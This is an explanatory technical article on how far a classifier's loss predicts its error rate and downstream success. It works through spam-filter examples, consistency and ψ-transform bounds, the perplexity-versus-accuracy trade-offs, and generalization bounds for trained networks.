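# Does lower loss predict better performance on the task? Evidence from learned classifiers

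## Loss, error and downstream success

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, and hospitals use them to flag patients at risk. To build one with machine learning, engineers collect examples with known labels, pick a family of functions with adjustable numbers (the parameters), and run a program that adjusts the parameters until a penalty, the loss, is low. The loss measures how badly the classifier's outputs fit the true labels. Engineers hope that a lower loss means more success at the job they built the classifier for, and much everyday practice in the field assumes it does.

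Most classifiers give a probability to every label and predict the label with the highest one. In an invented example, two spam filters, A and B, classify the same four messages.

| Message | True label | A: probability of spam | A: loss | B: probability of spam | B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize notification | spam | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Offer of cheap watches | spam | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
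| Lunch invitation | legitimate | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Supplier's invoice | legitimate | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Average | | | 0.51 | | 0.42 |

The loss here is cross-entropy, or log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the true label. Filter A gave the invoice a 0.30 probability of being legitimate, so its loss on that message is −ln 0.30, or 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The loss is zero when the probability given to the true label is 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

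The error rate is the share of examples that the classifier labels wrongly, or one minus its accuracy. Filter A mislabels only the invoice, an error rate of 25%. Filter B mislabels the watches and the invoice, an error rate of 50%. B therefore has the lower loss but makes twice as many errors. Both of its mistakes are near misses, which add little to its loss, and its loss on the two easy messages is lower than A's because it gives their correct labels higher probabilities. The same can happen with a larger set of messages.

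The owner of the inbox wants to read the mail that matters and be spared the rest, and doesn't care about the loss or the error rate for its own sake. Giving the owner that result is the downstream task, meaning the task on which people finally judge success, as distinct from the training objective. Losing one invoice may do more harm than letting through ten advertisements, but the error rate counts every mistake equally.

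### Two meanings of "expected loss on training data"

The phrase can mean the average loss over the examples in the training set. For a classifier *f* and *n* training examples, that average is

$$R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i), y_i),$$

the training loss, which statisticians also call the empirical risk. Or the phrase can mean the average over the whole distribution that produced those examples:

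$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\text{loss}(f(X), Y)].$$

This second quantity is the expected loss, or risk. McGill University's *Empirical Risk Minimization*, a chapter of course notes, gives the example of a spam filter, for which the distribution covers every email that anyone might ever send. Nobody can compute the risk, whereas the first average can be computed exactly from the training set.

The standard theory of learning starts from this difficulty. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out the usual response: the goal is a low risk, the distribution is unknown, so the learner minimises the average over the training set and assumes that the resulting function has a risk close to the lowest available. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) writes the relation as an identity that is trivial and still worth keeping in mind:

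$$R(f) = R_S(f) + \big(R(f) - R_S(f)\big).$$

Training lowers the first term but does not by itself keep the term in brackets, the generalization gap, small. A filter that stores every training message with its label and declares all other mail legitimate makes no errors on the training set but lets through every new piece of spam. At the other extreme, a filter that calls everything legitimate has almost no gap but is useless.

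To estimate the expected loss, engineers set aside some labelled examples before training and calculate the model's average loss on them, called the held-out loss. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions for this average to measure the expected loss: the evaluation examples must be independent of the model (not used to train it), they must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. Even then, the average is an estimate, which the McGill University notes call "just another proxy". The second condition is hard to meet for spam, because spammers change their wording once filters catch it.

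### Why nobody trains on the error rate directly

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure can't use the error rate, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the error rate unchanged. Suppose such a change to filter A lowers the invoice's probability of spam from 0.70 to 0.69. The filter still labels the invoice spam, so the error rate stays at 25%, but the cross-entropy loss on the invoice falls from 1.20 to 1.17. As Grosse explains in *Training a Classifier*, the derivative of the error rate is zero everywhere except at the boundary between two labels, where the error rate jumps and has no derivative.

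*Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that minimising the number of training errors is NP-hard even for linear rules, so no known method is fast in every case. Engineers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex function that stands in for the error rate. Grosse compares two such losses, cross-entropy and squared error, on a positive example to which a model gives a probability of 0.01 or 0.00001. Squared error is almost the same in both cases, so it gives the model hardly any signal that moving from 0.00001 to 0.01 is an improvement. Cross-entropy is 4.6 at 0.01 and 11.5 at 0.00001. But Grosse also points out that someone who cares only about the label would call the two predictions equally wrong. Cross-entropy's sensitivity to such differences makes it good for training, but also means that it can change while the error rate stays the same.

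*Deep learning*, another set of course notes, from the University of Cambridge, gives an informal argument for expecting errors to fall when the surrogate falls. A small cross-entropy requires a high probability on the true label, which leaves less for the others, so the true label tends to get the highest probability. On the view that only accuracy matters, the notes say, engineers choose this loss and "cross our fingers". Some theorems give stronger support for this expectation, under certain conditions.

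The same notes reject that view. They treat a neural network as a probability model, for which the proper measure of quality is the probability it gives to the data, so cross-entropy is not a proxy for another measure. That position is sound for a user who needs good probabilities, such as a weather forecaster, but it does not help the owner of the inbox, because the filter has to put each message in one folder or the other.

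### Language models are classifiers too

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a sentence about the water of Walden Pond that breaks off after "beautifully": "blue", "green" and "clear" are likely continuations and "refrigerator" is not. The model has a list of possible labels, its vocabulary, and chooses among them. Teaching notes from Calvin University describe the mechanism in just these terms. A network turns the context into a list of numbers, computes a score *z* for every word in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

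$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. A spam filter with two labels can use the same formula. The true label is whatever token comes next in the text, so no human has to annotate anything, and developers can train on most of what people have put on the internet.

The loss is again cross-entropy, averaged over tokens. Researchers often report its exponential, the perplexity:

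$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

Singh (2024), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, defines perplexity as the *N*th root of the inverse probability of the test text, and interprets it as a weighted average of the number of words that could come next. A cross-entropy of 3 nats per token is a perplexity of about 20, the same as a model would get by spreading its probability evenly over 20 candidates at every position. Perplexity and cross-entropy always rank models in the same order on the same tokens.

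Developers usually train such models in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on broad data. Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task, such as spam detection, for which a few thousand labelled emails might be enough. During both stages, the program saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals.

### How held-out loss became the usual guide

Researchers score models on unseen data partly because of DARPA, the American defence research agency. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, DARPA had spent decades funding research that promised advances in translation and vision, but had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it began having researchers work on a concrete problem with public training data, then judging their systems on data it had withheld from them. This scheme spread to the rest of the field.

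Engineers use held-out loss to decide when to stop a training run. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes this method, called early stopping. Engineers set aside part of the training data as a validation set, stop training when the error on it starts to rise, and keep the parameters that gave the lowest error. They choose settings such as model size or learning rate in the same way, by training several versions and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. The chosen version's low loss is partly due to luck on that particular validation set, so an unbiased final estimate requires a separate test set that played no part in the choice.

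Accuracy on held-out data could be used for all of this, and sometimes it works well. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, trained networks on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets and compared ways of picking a checkpoint. No criterion was best in every case, but when training ran to its full length, picking by the target metric often did as well as picking by a loss, or better. When the same criterion was also used to decide when to stop training, the target metrics could do worse. A plausible explanation is that accuracy can stay flat for many passes over the data while the loss is still slowly falling, so a rule that stops training after a fixed number of passes without improvement stops too early.

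The case for loss is stronger with language models. Every token of held-out text contributes to the loss, while a benchmark question is only marked right or wrong, and small models answer hard questions no better than chance. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses validation loss as its primary measure for this reason. All seven of its modified training recipes beat the baseline's mean accuracy of 41.0% on five benchmarks, but the recipe with the lowest loss was not the most accurate. Individual benchmark scores were too noisy to rank the recipes finely. Loss also falls smoothly as developers use more computation, so they can forecast a large run's loss from smaller runs.

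Among similar runs, validation loss is a rather good guide to benchmark performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted benchmark results against validation loss and found that models of different sizes, with different ways of stretching limited data, all fell on one curve. For the hardest benchmarks, the result plotted was itself a loss, on the text of the correct answer, so that part of the finding relates one loss to another. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) measured how far accuracy fell below its peak when the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was kept. In single-language training, the average shortfall was 2.1% for Arabic and 1.8% for English, and accuracy usually peaked after that checkpoint. In bilingual training, the shortfall was 0.6%.

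Loss is a much worse predictor of task performance across dissimilar models. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by cross-entropy on general web text. The rank correlation with accuracy on six hard benchmarks was 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A ranking they fitted to the models' token-by-token predictions on worked solutions reached 0.81.

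### The three steps from loss to success

An engineer who infers success from a low training loss makes three inferences, and each can fail while the other two hold.

The first step goes from the training examples to new examples from the same source. The filter that memorises its training mail fails at this step. Vapnik warned more generally that when there are too few examples for the flexibility of the function, even zero training errors do not guarantee a low probability of error on new examples.

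The second step goes from loss to error rate on the same kind of data. It fails for filter B, and it largely fails for a language model in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025). That model had one billion parameters and trained for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss began to rise, which is usually the signal to stop training, but its accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks continued to improve. The loss depends on the absolute probability of the text, whereas a multiple-choice answer depends only on which option gets the highest probability, and the margin between right and wrong options was still widening. The benchmark questions were not drawn from the validation text, so this is not a pure example of the second step, but the mechanism belongs to it.

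The third inference goes from the measured task to the downstream task. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) report a case where almost only this inference fails. They pretrained models to fill in hidden symbols in written descriptions of molecules, then used them to predict chemical properties such as activity against HIV. In one run they compared 17 checkpoints over four passes through the data. The pretraining loss fell on both held-out molecules and the molecules of the downstream tasks, but property prediction after fine-tuning levelled off early. When the researchers froze the network and trained only a linear layer on top, a lower pretraining loss went with worse results on 26 of 36 tasks. Making the model larger, by contrast, mostly both lowered the loss and improved the predictions.

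## What a low expected loss guarantees about the error rate

Even if engineers know a classifier's expected loss exactly, without sampling error, they still have to work out what it implies about the error rate. There are proofs for this step.

The simplest one starts from the cost of a single mistake. Because a classifier predicts its most probable label, a wrong prediction means that the true label's probability is no higher than the predicted one's. The two can't add up to more than 1, so the true label has at most 0.5. Every mistake therefore costs at least −ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. Correct answers never cost less than zero. It follows that

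$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{\text{expected loss}}{\ln 2},$$

for any number of labels. A classifier with an expected loss of 0.1 makes mistakes on at most 14.4% of examples, which is a useful thing to know. At a loss of 0.5 the limit is 72%, worse than tossing a coin between two labels, and from 0.693 upwards there is no limit at all. The same arithmetic applies to the average loss on any set of examples. For the two spam filters in the first section's table it allows error rates of up to 74% and 61%, when the filters actually had 25% and 50%. For a language model with a cross-entropy of 3 nats per token it gives nothing.

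This bound is the tightest possible given only the loss. For example, a classifier that assigns probability 1 to the true label on 85.6% of examples, and just under 0.5 on the rest, has a loss of 0.1 and an error rate of 14.4%.

### Excess loss and excess error

A loss of 0.5 can come from a poor classifier or from unpredictable labels. If every message in an inbox has a 0.6 probability of being spam, whatever its wording, the best possible filter assigns each message that probability. Its expected loss is 0.673 nats and its error rate is 40%, and no filter can improve on either figure. The ln 2 bound guarantees only that this filter's error rate is at most 97%.

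A better comparison is between excess loss and excess error. The excess loss is a classifier's expected loss minus the lowest achievable expected loss, and the excess error is the same difference for the error rate. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows how large the excess error can be for a given excess loss, for classifiers with two labels and a wide range of surrogate losses.

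Their setting uses a score instead of a probability. A positive score means spam and a negative score means legitimate. The margin *m* is the score if the message is spam and minus the score if it isn't, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The surrogate loss is a function φ(*m*). If the filter turns a score *s* into a spam probability of 1/(1 + e^−*s*), cross-entropy becomes φ(*m*) = ln(1 + e^−*m*), which statisticians call the logistic loss.

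Take one message whose true probability of being spam is η. The expected loss of a score *s* is ηφ(*s*) + (1 − η)φ(−*s*). Let *H*(η) be the lowest expected loss over all scores, and *H*⁻(η) the lowest over scores on the wrong side of zero, the side of the less likely label. If *H*⁻(η) is strictly greater than *H*(η) whenever η differs from 0.5, every score on the wrong side has an expected loss above the minimum. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss function φ with this property "classification-calibrated". Other authors call it consistent, which avoids confusion with the calibration of probabilities.

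They proved that if a loss is consistent, driving the excess loss to zero drives the excess error to zero for every distribution of messages, and that this fails for some distributions if the loss is not consistent. A convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at a margin *m* of zero and slopes downwards there. The logistic loss, the hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − *m*), and the exponential loss of AdaBoost, e^−*m*, all meet this condition.

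A loss with a kink at zero fails the test. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^−2*m* for negative margins and e^−*m* for positive ones. It fails even though it is strictly convex and always decreasing. For a message with η = 0.6, the score that minimizes expected loss is exactly zero, and the same is true for every η from 1/3 to 2/3. A filter's expected loss can therefore be arbitrarily close to the minimum while its scores for such messages are slightly on the wrong side of zero.

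For consistent losses, the size of the guarantee comes from a function they call the ψ-transform. Let θ = |2η − 1|, the difference between the two labels' true probabilities. Choosing the less likely label for a message adds exactly θ to the chance of a mistake, and adds at least *H*⁻ − *H* to the expected loss. The function ψ relates these two amounts:

$$\psi(\theta) = H^{-}\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right) - H\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right).$$

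(Where this expression isn't convex, ψ is the largest convex function that lies below it.) Convexity then allows the step from single messages to averages, by Jensen's inequality, and the result is

$$\psi(\text{excess error}) \le \text{excess loss}.$$

No tighter bound of this kind is possible, because for any excess error between 0 and 1, there is a distribution and a classifier with that excess error whose excess loss is arbitrarily close to ψ of that error.

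For a convex loss, the cheapest way to be on the wrong side is to stand right at zero, so *H*⁻ is simply φ(0). That makes the logistic case short. At a score of zero the loss is ln 2. The expected cross-entropy is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one, and its value there is the entropy, −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η). Subtracting gives

$$\psi(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1+\theta)\ln(1+\theta) + (1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta)\big] = \frac{\theta^2}{2} + \frac{\theta^4}{12} + \dots$$

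Every further term is positive, so ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, and therefore

$$\text{excess error} \le \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}.$$

A small excess loss can come with a large increase in the error rate. In the inbox with η = 0.6 everywhere, a filter that gives every message a spam probability just under 0.5 calls everything legitimate and is wrong 60% of the time, 20 points more than necessary. Its expected loss is 0.693 nats, against the minimum of 0.673. The excess is about 0.02 nats, or 3% of the total. For that excess, the upper bound on the added error is √0.04, or 20 points, which the filter reaches almost exactly.

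A second filter in the same inbox gives every message a spam probability of 0.7. Its excess loss is slightly larger, 0.023 nats, but it makes no more mistakes than the best possible filter, because 0.7 and 0.6 lead to the same decision. So an excess loss of about 0.02 nats can come with 20 extra percentage points of error or with none.

### When labels are less noisy

The worst case requires messages whose labels are nearly as uncertain as a coin toss, but labels are often clearer than that. Most people would agree on whether a given email is spam, so η is near 0 or 1 for most mail. Bartlett and colleagues proved a stronger bound for cases like this.

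Its simplest form requires every message to have a true spam probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Then θ is never below 0.8, and each wrong decision adds at least ψ(0.8) = 0.368 nats to the loss. The ratio θ/ψ(θ) is largest at the smallest θ that occurs, so the excess error is at most 0.8/0.368, or about 2.2, times the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.02 then allows at most 4.3 points of excess error instead of 20. If the labels have no noise, θ is always 1 and ψ(1) = ln 2, which gives the simple bound again.

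In cases between these extremes, the excess loss is raised to a power between one half and one. For example, the power is 2/3 if the share of messages with η within ε of 0.5 shrinks in proportion to ε. *Beyond Tsybakov* (2025) obtains the same powers from a weaker condition that depends on both the model and the label noise. These results seem more relevant to spam than to language, where several next words are often about equally good. In either case, the engineer has to know the lowest achievable loss to calculate the excess, and nobody knows it for real text.

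### Smooth losses and hinge losses

The square root also appears for losses other than the logistic loss. The table gives the ψ-transform for four losses and the largest excess error each allows at two levels of excess loss.

| Loss | Formula | ψ(θ) | Excess loss 0.01 | Excess loss 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − *m*) | θ | 1 point | 0.01 points |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − *m*)² | θ² | 10 points | 1 point |
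| Exponential | e^−*m* | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 14 points | 1.4 points |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^−*m*) | about θ²/2 | 14 points | 1.4 points |

The losses have different scales, so the useful comparison is within each row. When the excess loss falls by a factor of 100, the bound also falls by a factor of 100 for the hinge loss, but only by a factor of 10 for the other three losses.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, proved that this division is general. Any convex loss of the margin that is twice continuously differentiable, with a negative slope and positive curvature at zero, has exactly a square-root rate. Frongillo and Waggoner (2021) had already shown that such losses could do no better than a square root under somewhat stronger conditions, and that consistent piecewise-linear losses, like the hinge, have a linear rate.

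The proof depends on which score minimizes the expected loss. With a smooth loss, this score moves towards zero as η moves towards 0.5. For the logistic loss it is about 2θ. Near its minimum, the expected logistic loss is a parabola with a curvature of about ¼, so moving the score from 2θ to zero, where the prediction changes, raises the expected loss by about ½ × ¼ × (2θ)² = θ²/2. The increase is quadratic because the distance to zero and the slope along the way both shrink with θ. With the hinge loss, the minimizing score stays at 1 or −1 however close η is to 0.5, and the expected loss rises linearly, with slope θ, between there and zero. Moving the score to zero therefore raises the expected loss by θ. In the inbox with η = 0.6, the filter that calls everything legitimate has an excess hinge loss of at least 0.2, which is equal to its excess error.

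Mao and colleagues extended the square-root result to many labels, including the cross-entropy with softmax that language models use. For cross-entropy, the bound is √(2 × excess loss) however many labels there are, but for some related losses it grows with the number of labels. Generalised cross-entropy, for example, replaces −ln *p* with (1 − *p*^α)/α, and its bound has an extra factor of *n*^(α/2) for *n* labels. With α = 0.5 and 10,000 labels, the bound is ten times as large. Mao and colleagues suggest that this difference may partly explain why cross-entropy is popular.

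Cross-entropy may still be a better choice than the hinge loss. Gradient descent works better on smooth losses, especially with deep networks, so training with cross-entropy may reach a much lower excess loss in the same time. The square root of that excess loss can then be smaller than the excess loss reached with the hinge loss. These rates also describe only the guarantees, and a classifier usually does better than its guarantee.

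A loss can also be smooth and still have a linear rate. In *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) constructed a convex, smooth loss whose excess error is at most a constant times the excess loss. When built from cross-entropy for two labels, their loss is a straight line where the labels' scores differ by less than 1, and a shifted logistic curve beyond that. The straight stretch keeps the score that minimizes expected loss away from zero, as with the hinge, and the curves join it without a kink. The square-root theorem doesn't apply because it requires positive curvature at zero, where this loss is straight. The constant is the number of labels, so the guarantee would be worthless for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens unless the excess loss were tiny. Cao and colleagues show that choosing the label at random, with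 probabilities that their method computes, reduces the constant to 1. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) proposes another family of smooth losses with linear rates.

### When the model can't represent the best classifier

All these bounds compare a classifier with the best of all possible functions. Engineers choose from a limited family, such as linear models or networks of a certain size, and the classifier with the lowest loss in that family may classify poorly. Zhong (2025) argues in the doctoral thesis *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that consistency in the usual sense is not relevant to learning with such a family.

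Suppose a spam filter counts the links in a message and multiplies the count by a single weight *w* to get the spam score. 90% of the mail is spam with one link, and 10% is legitimate newsletters with 20 links. With any positive weight, the filter labels everything spam and has an error rate of 10%, while with any negative weight it labels everything legitimate and has an error rate of 90%. The lowest expected cross-entropy is 0.68 nats, at *w* = −0.06, and every positive weight has a loss above 0.693. Minimising the loss therefore picks a filter with nine times as many errors as one with a positive weight. This happens because the newsletters' scores are 20 times the weight, so even a small positive weight gives them a high enough loss to outweigh their small number. Cross-entropy is a consistent loss, and a more flexible filter that scored the two kinds of message separately would get both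 the loss and the error rate down to zero.

*H*-consistency bounds, where *H* stands for the family of available functions (the hypothesis set), take this into account. They compare a classifier with the best in its own family, and they contain a correction that Mao and colleagues call the minimizability gap. This gap is the lowest expected loss that any single member of the family achieves, minus the average loss if one could choose a different member for every input. The bound has the form

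$$E - E^*_H + M_E \;\le\; \Gamma\big(L - L^*_H + M_L\big),$$

where *E* and *L* are the classifier's error rate and expected loss, the starred terms are the lowest values in the family, and *M* is the gap for each. For cross-entropy, Γ(*t*) = √(2*t*).

For the link-counting filter, giving each message its own weight could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the gap for the loss is the full 0.68. Even for the filter with the lowest loss in the family, the right-hand side is √(2 × 0.68), or 116%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Further training can't shrink the gap, because it depends on the family, the loss and the data, not on how well the engineer has minimised the loss.

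The gap is zero if the family includes every function, or if one member matches the best available prediction at every input. Mao and colleagues consider this relevant to complex neural networks, and Cao and colleagues leave restricted families out of their analysis because they consider very large networks flexible enough. That assumption is reasonable for a large network, but much less so for a linear risk score or a small model built to run on a phone. This flexibility also makes it easier for a network to memorise its training examples.

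Preferring a consistent loss can be a mistake when the classifier is chosen from a restricted family. Long and Servedio showed in 2013 that minimising a consistent loss can leave a constant error rate in cases where minimising an inconsistent one brings the error close to zero.

### Why the bound does not rank two classifiers

Engineers want to know which of two classifiers is better more often than they want to know how bad one could be. An upper bound on the error rate isn't enough to decide which is better. A lower loss gives a lower bound, but the classifier with the higher bound may have an error rate so far below it that it makes fewer errors than the other.

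Take two new classifiers for the same two-label task. Classifier A is right on 90% of examples and always has a confidence of 0.999, meaning the probability it gives to the label it chooses. Classifier B is right on 80% and always has a confidence of 0.8. Their expected losses are

$$L_A = -0.9\ln 0.999 - 0.1\ln 0.001 \approx 0.69,$$
$$L_B = -0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 0.50.$$

B has a lower loss than A but twice the error rate. The ln 2 bound puts the maximum error rate at almost 100% for A and 72% for B, which is correct but doesn't help in choosing between them. Nearly all of A's loss comes from its mistakes, which add 6.9 nats each to the total loss, compared with 1.6 for each of B's.

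Dividing all of A's scores by about 3.1 before turning them into probabilities lowers its confidence from 0.999 to 0.9 without changing any of its decisions. A's loss falls to 0.33, well below B's, while its error rate stays at 10%. For a classifier with constant confidence, the loss is lowest when the confidence equals the accuracy, as B's already does, so 0.33 is the lowest loss A can reach without changing a decision. The other 0.37 nats of A's original loss came from overconfidence, and this part of the loss can grow during training while accuracy improves.

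Unless one of two classifiers has a loss of exactly zero, their losses alone can't show which makes fewer errors. With two labels, a classifier can have any loss below ln 2 and make no mistakes, as long as it always gives the true label more than half the probability. Above ln 2 it must make some mistakes, but they can be arbitrarily rare if it gives the true label a low enough probability each time it is wrong. Any loss above zero is also compatible with some mistakes.

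### How much accuracy extra confidence requires

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, turned this kind of example into a formula. They consider a task with two labels and a model that always has the same confidence *c*. If its accuracy is *a*, its loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) is

$$L = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c).$$

A second model has a higher confidence *c*′. The accuracy *a*′ at which it has the same loss follows from setting −*a*′ ln *c*′ − (1 − *a*′) ln(1 − *c*′) equal to *L* and solving:

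$$a' = \frac{-\ln(1-c') - L}{\ln c' - \ln(1-c')}.$$

If the second model's accuracy is below *a*′, choosing the model with the lower perplexity means rejecting the second model, even if it is more accurate than the first. Plotting *a*′ against confidence gives a curve of equal perplexity.

With classifier B as the first model, the formula gives these values.

| Confidence of the second model | Accuracy it needs to match B's loss |
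|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82.0% |
| 0.99 | 89.3% |
| 0.999 | 92.8% |
| 0.9999 | 94.6% |

A's 90% accuracy is below the 92.8% required at its confidence. At high confidence, correct answers add almost no loss and each mistake adds −ln(1 − *c*′), so the highest error rate a model can have is roughly *L* divided by that amount. As the confidence approaches 1, the loss per mistake grows without limit and the required accuracy approaches 100%.

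Veličković and colleagues found that, for many increases in confidence over a model that guesses at random, accuracy must rise by more than five to ten percentage points for the loss to fall. For instance, if the random model has a confidence of 0.6, a model with a confidence of 0.8 must be right on 64.6% of examples to match its loss. If the second model were right on 60%, it would have a higher loss than the random model despite being more accurate.

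The curves can also slope the other way. Suppose the first model is right on 90% of examples with a confidence of only 0.6, so its loss is 0.55. A model with a confidence of 0.8 has the same loss at an accuracy of 76.3%. If its accuracy were slightly higher than that, selection by perplexity would choose it and give up more than 13 points of accuracy. The paper calls such regions "unjustified free lunch" zones. This is the reverse of classifier A's case, because here the more accurate model is rejected for having too little confidence.

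Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that constant confidence is a strong assumption. On a real dataset, there may be no single confidence value that fits both a model's loss and its accuracy. They therefore do not use the curves for trained models, and instead compare loss with accuracy directly over a training run on a parity task. They also prove a theorem about models that copy long strings.

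Correcting each model's confidence before comparing losses would fix both of these examples, as it did for A and B, but it doesn't work in general because a real model's confidence varies from one input to the next. For example, a classifier C might be certain and right on half of the inputs, and 55% confident and right 55% of the time on the other half. Its loss is 0.34 and its accuracy is 77.5%, while B has a loss of 0.50 and an accuracy of 80%. C has the lower loss but makes more mistakes. Correcting confidence wouldn't change this, because both classifiers are already perfectly calibrated, with probabilities that match the observed frequencies.

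## From the training set to new inputs

The bounds on the error rate start from a classifier's expected loss, but engineers can only measure its loss on particular examples. If they trained it on those same examples, a low loss may be very weak evidence that its expected loss is low. For example, a spam filter could be a lookup table that stores its training mail and labels every other message legitimate. If half of all mail is spam, this filter misclassifies about half of new messages. More training mail doesn't help much, because few new messages are exact copies of old ones.

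The table would fit random labels just as well, so its perfect score is no evidence that it has learned anything about spam. Overfitting is a milder and more common form of this failure. The classifier fits coincidences in its training examples, such as a surname that appeared only in spam, so it makes more mistakes on new inputs.

### One classifier and fresh examples

Suppose an engineer finishes building a classifier and only then tests it on *n* new examples, drawn independently from the same distribution. Each example is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability *E*, the true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured error rate *Ê* can stray from it:

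$$P\big(|\hat{E} - E| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 10,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, ε is √(ln 40 / 20,000), or 0.0136, so the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% probability. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters or the training method. It holds even for a lookup table with a billion entries, and the test would show that the table's error rate is close to 50%.

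Now suppose the engineer tests 1,000 classifiers on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best. To allow for the luck in the best score, the engineer divides the 5% chance of failure among all *M* classifiers, which gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where δ is the total chance of failure. For 1,000 classifiers the margin is 2.3 points, and for a million it is 3.0. Reuse is cheap because the cost grows only with the logarithm of *M*.

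This calculation assumes that all the classifiers existed before anyone looked at the scores. An engineer who uses the results to adjust the next design is choosing from a much larger set, which includes every classifier they would have built if the scores had been different. How much this distorts scores in practice has to be measured.

### A classifier chosen by fitting the data

Training is also a choice among many classifiers, and it uses the training examples to make that choice. A guarantee based on the training error therefore has to cover every classifier that the procedure could have chosen. If there are *M* of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them satisfy

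$$E(f) \le E_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where *E* is the true error rate and *E*_S the error rate on the training set. Statisticians call this uniform convergence, because the training errors of all the classifiers are close to their true error rates at the same time.

The bound can be useful even when *M* is huge. Suppose a developer leaves a language model unchanged and searches for the 20-token prompt that makes it classify best. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰ such prompts, but with 10,000 labelled examples the margin is only about 10 points. With 100 examples it is more than 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) cites the size of the prompt space as one reason such bounds fail on small datasets.

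Training the network itself gives a much larger margin. A small image classifier with 1.65 million parameters, stored at 32 bits each, has about 2^(53 million) possible settings. With 50,000 training examples, the margin is about 1,900 percentage points. Researchers call a bound on the error rate vacuous when it is no lower than 100%, which an error rate can't exceed anyway.

Counting doesn't work for a family with infinitely many members, such as all straight lines in a plane. Theorists use a measure of capacity instead, meaning how flexibly the family can fit arbitrary labels. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which the family can give every possible combination of two labels. For lines in a plane it is 3, as Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018) explain in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*. A line can split three points in every way unless they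 are in a row, but no four points allow this. With VC dimension *d*, the bound has the form

$$E(f) \le E_S(f) + C\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where *C* is a constant. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a family has uniform convergence, whatever the distribution, exactly when its capacity is finite. Lookup tables can give any labels to any number of messages, so their VC dimension is infinite.

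Capacity is not the same as the number of parameters. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(α*x*), which have one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a large α makes the curve oscillate fast enough to match the labels.

Another measure, Rademacher complexity, depends on the actual inputs. To calculate it, we give those inputs random labels of +1 and −1, find the member of the family that fits the labels best, and average the quality of that fit over many labellings. A family that can fit any labels scores 1, the maximum.

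### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran something close to that test on real networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on random labels, with the same architecture and training settings. These are the results without explicit measures against overfitting.

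| Network | Parameters | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |

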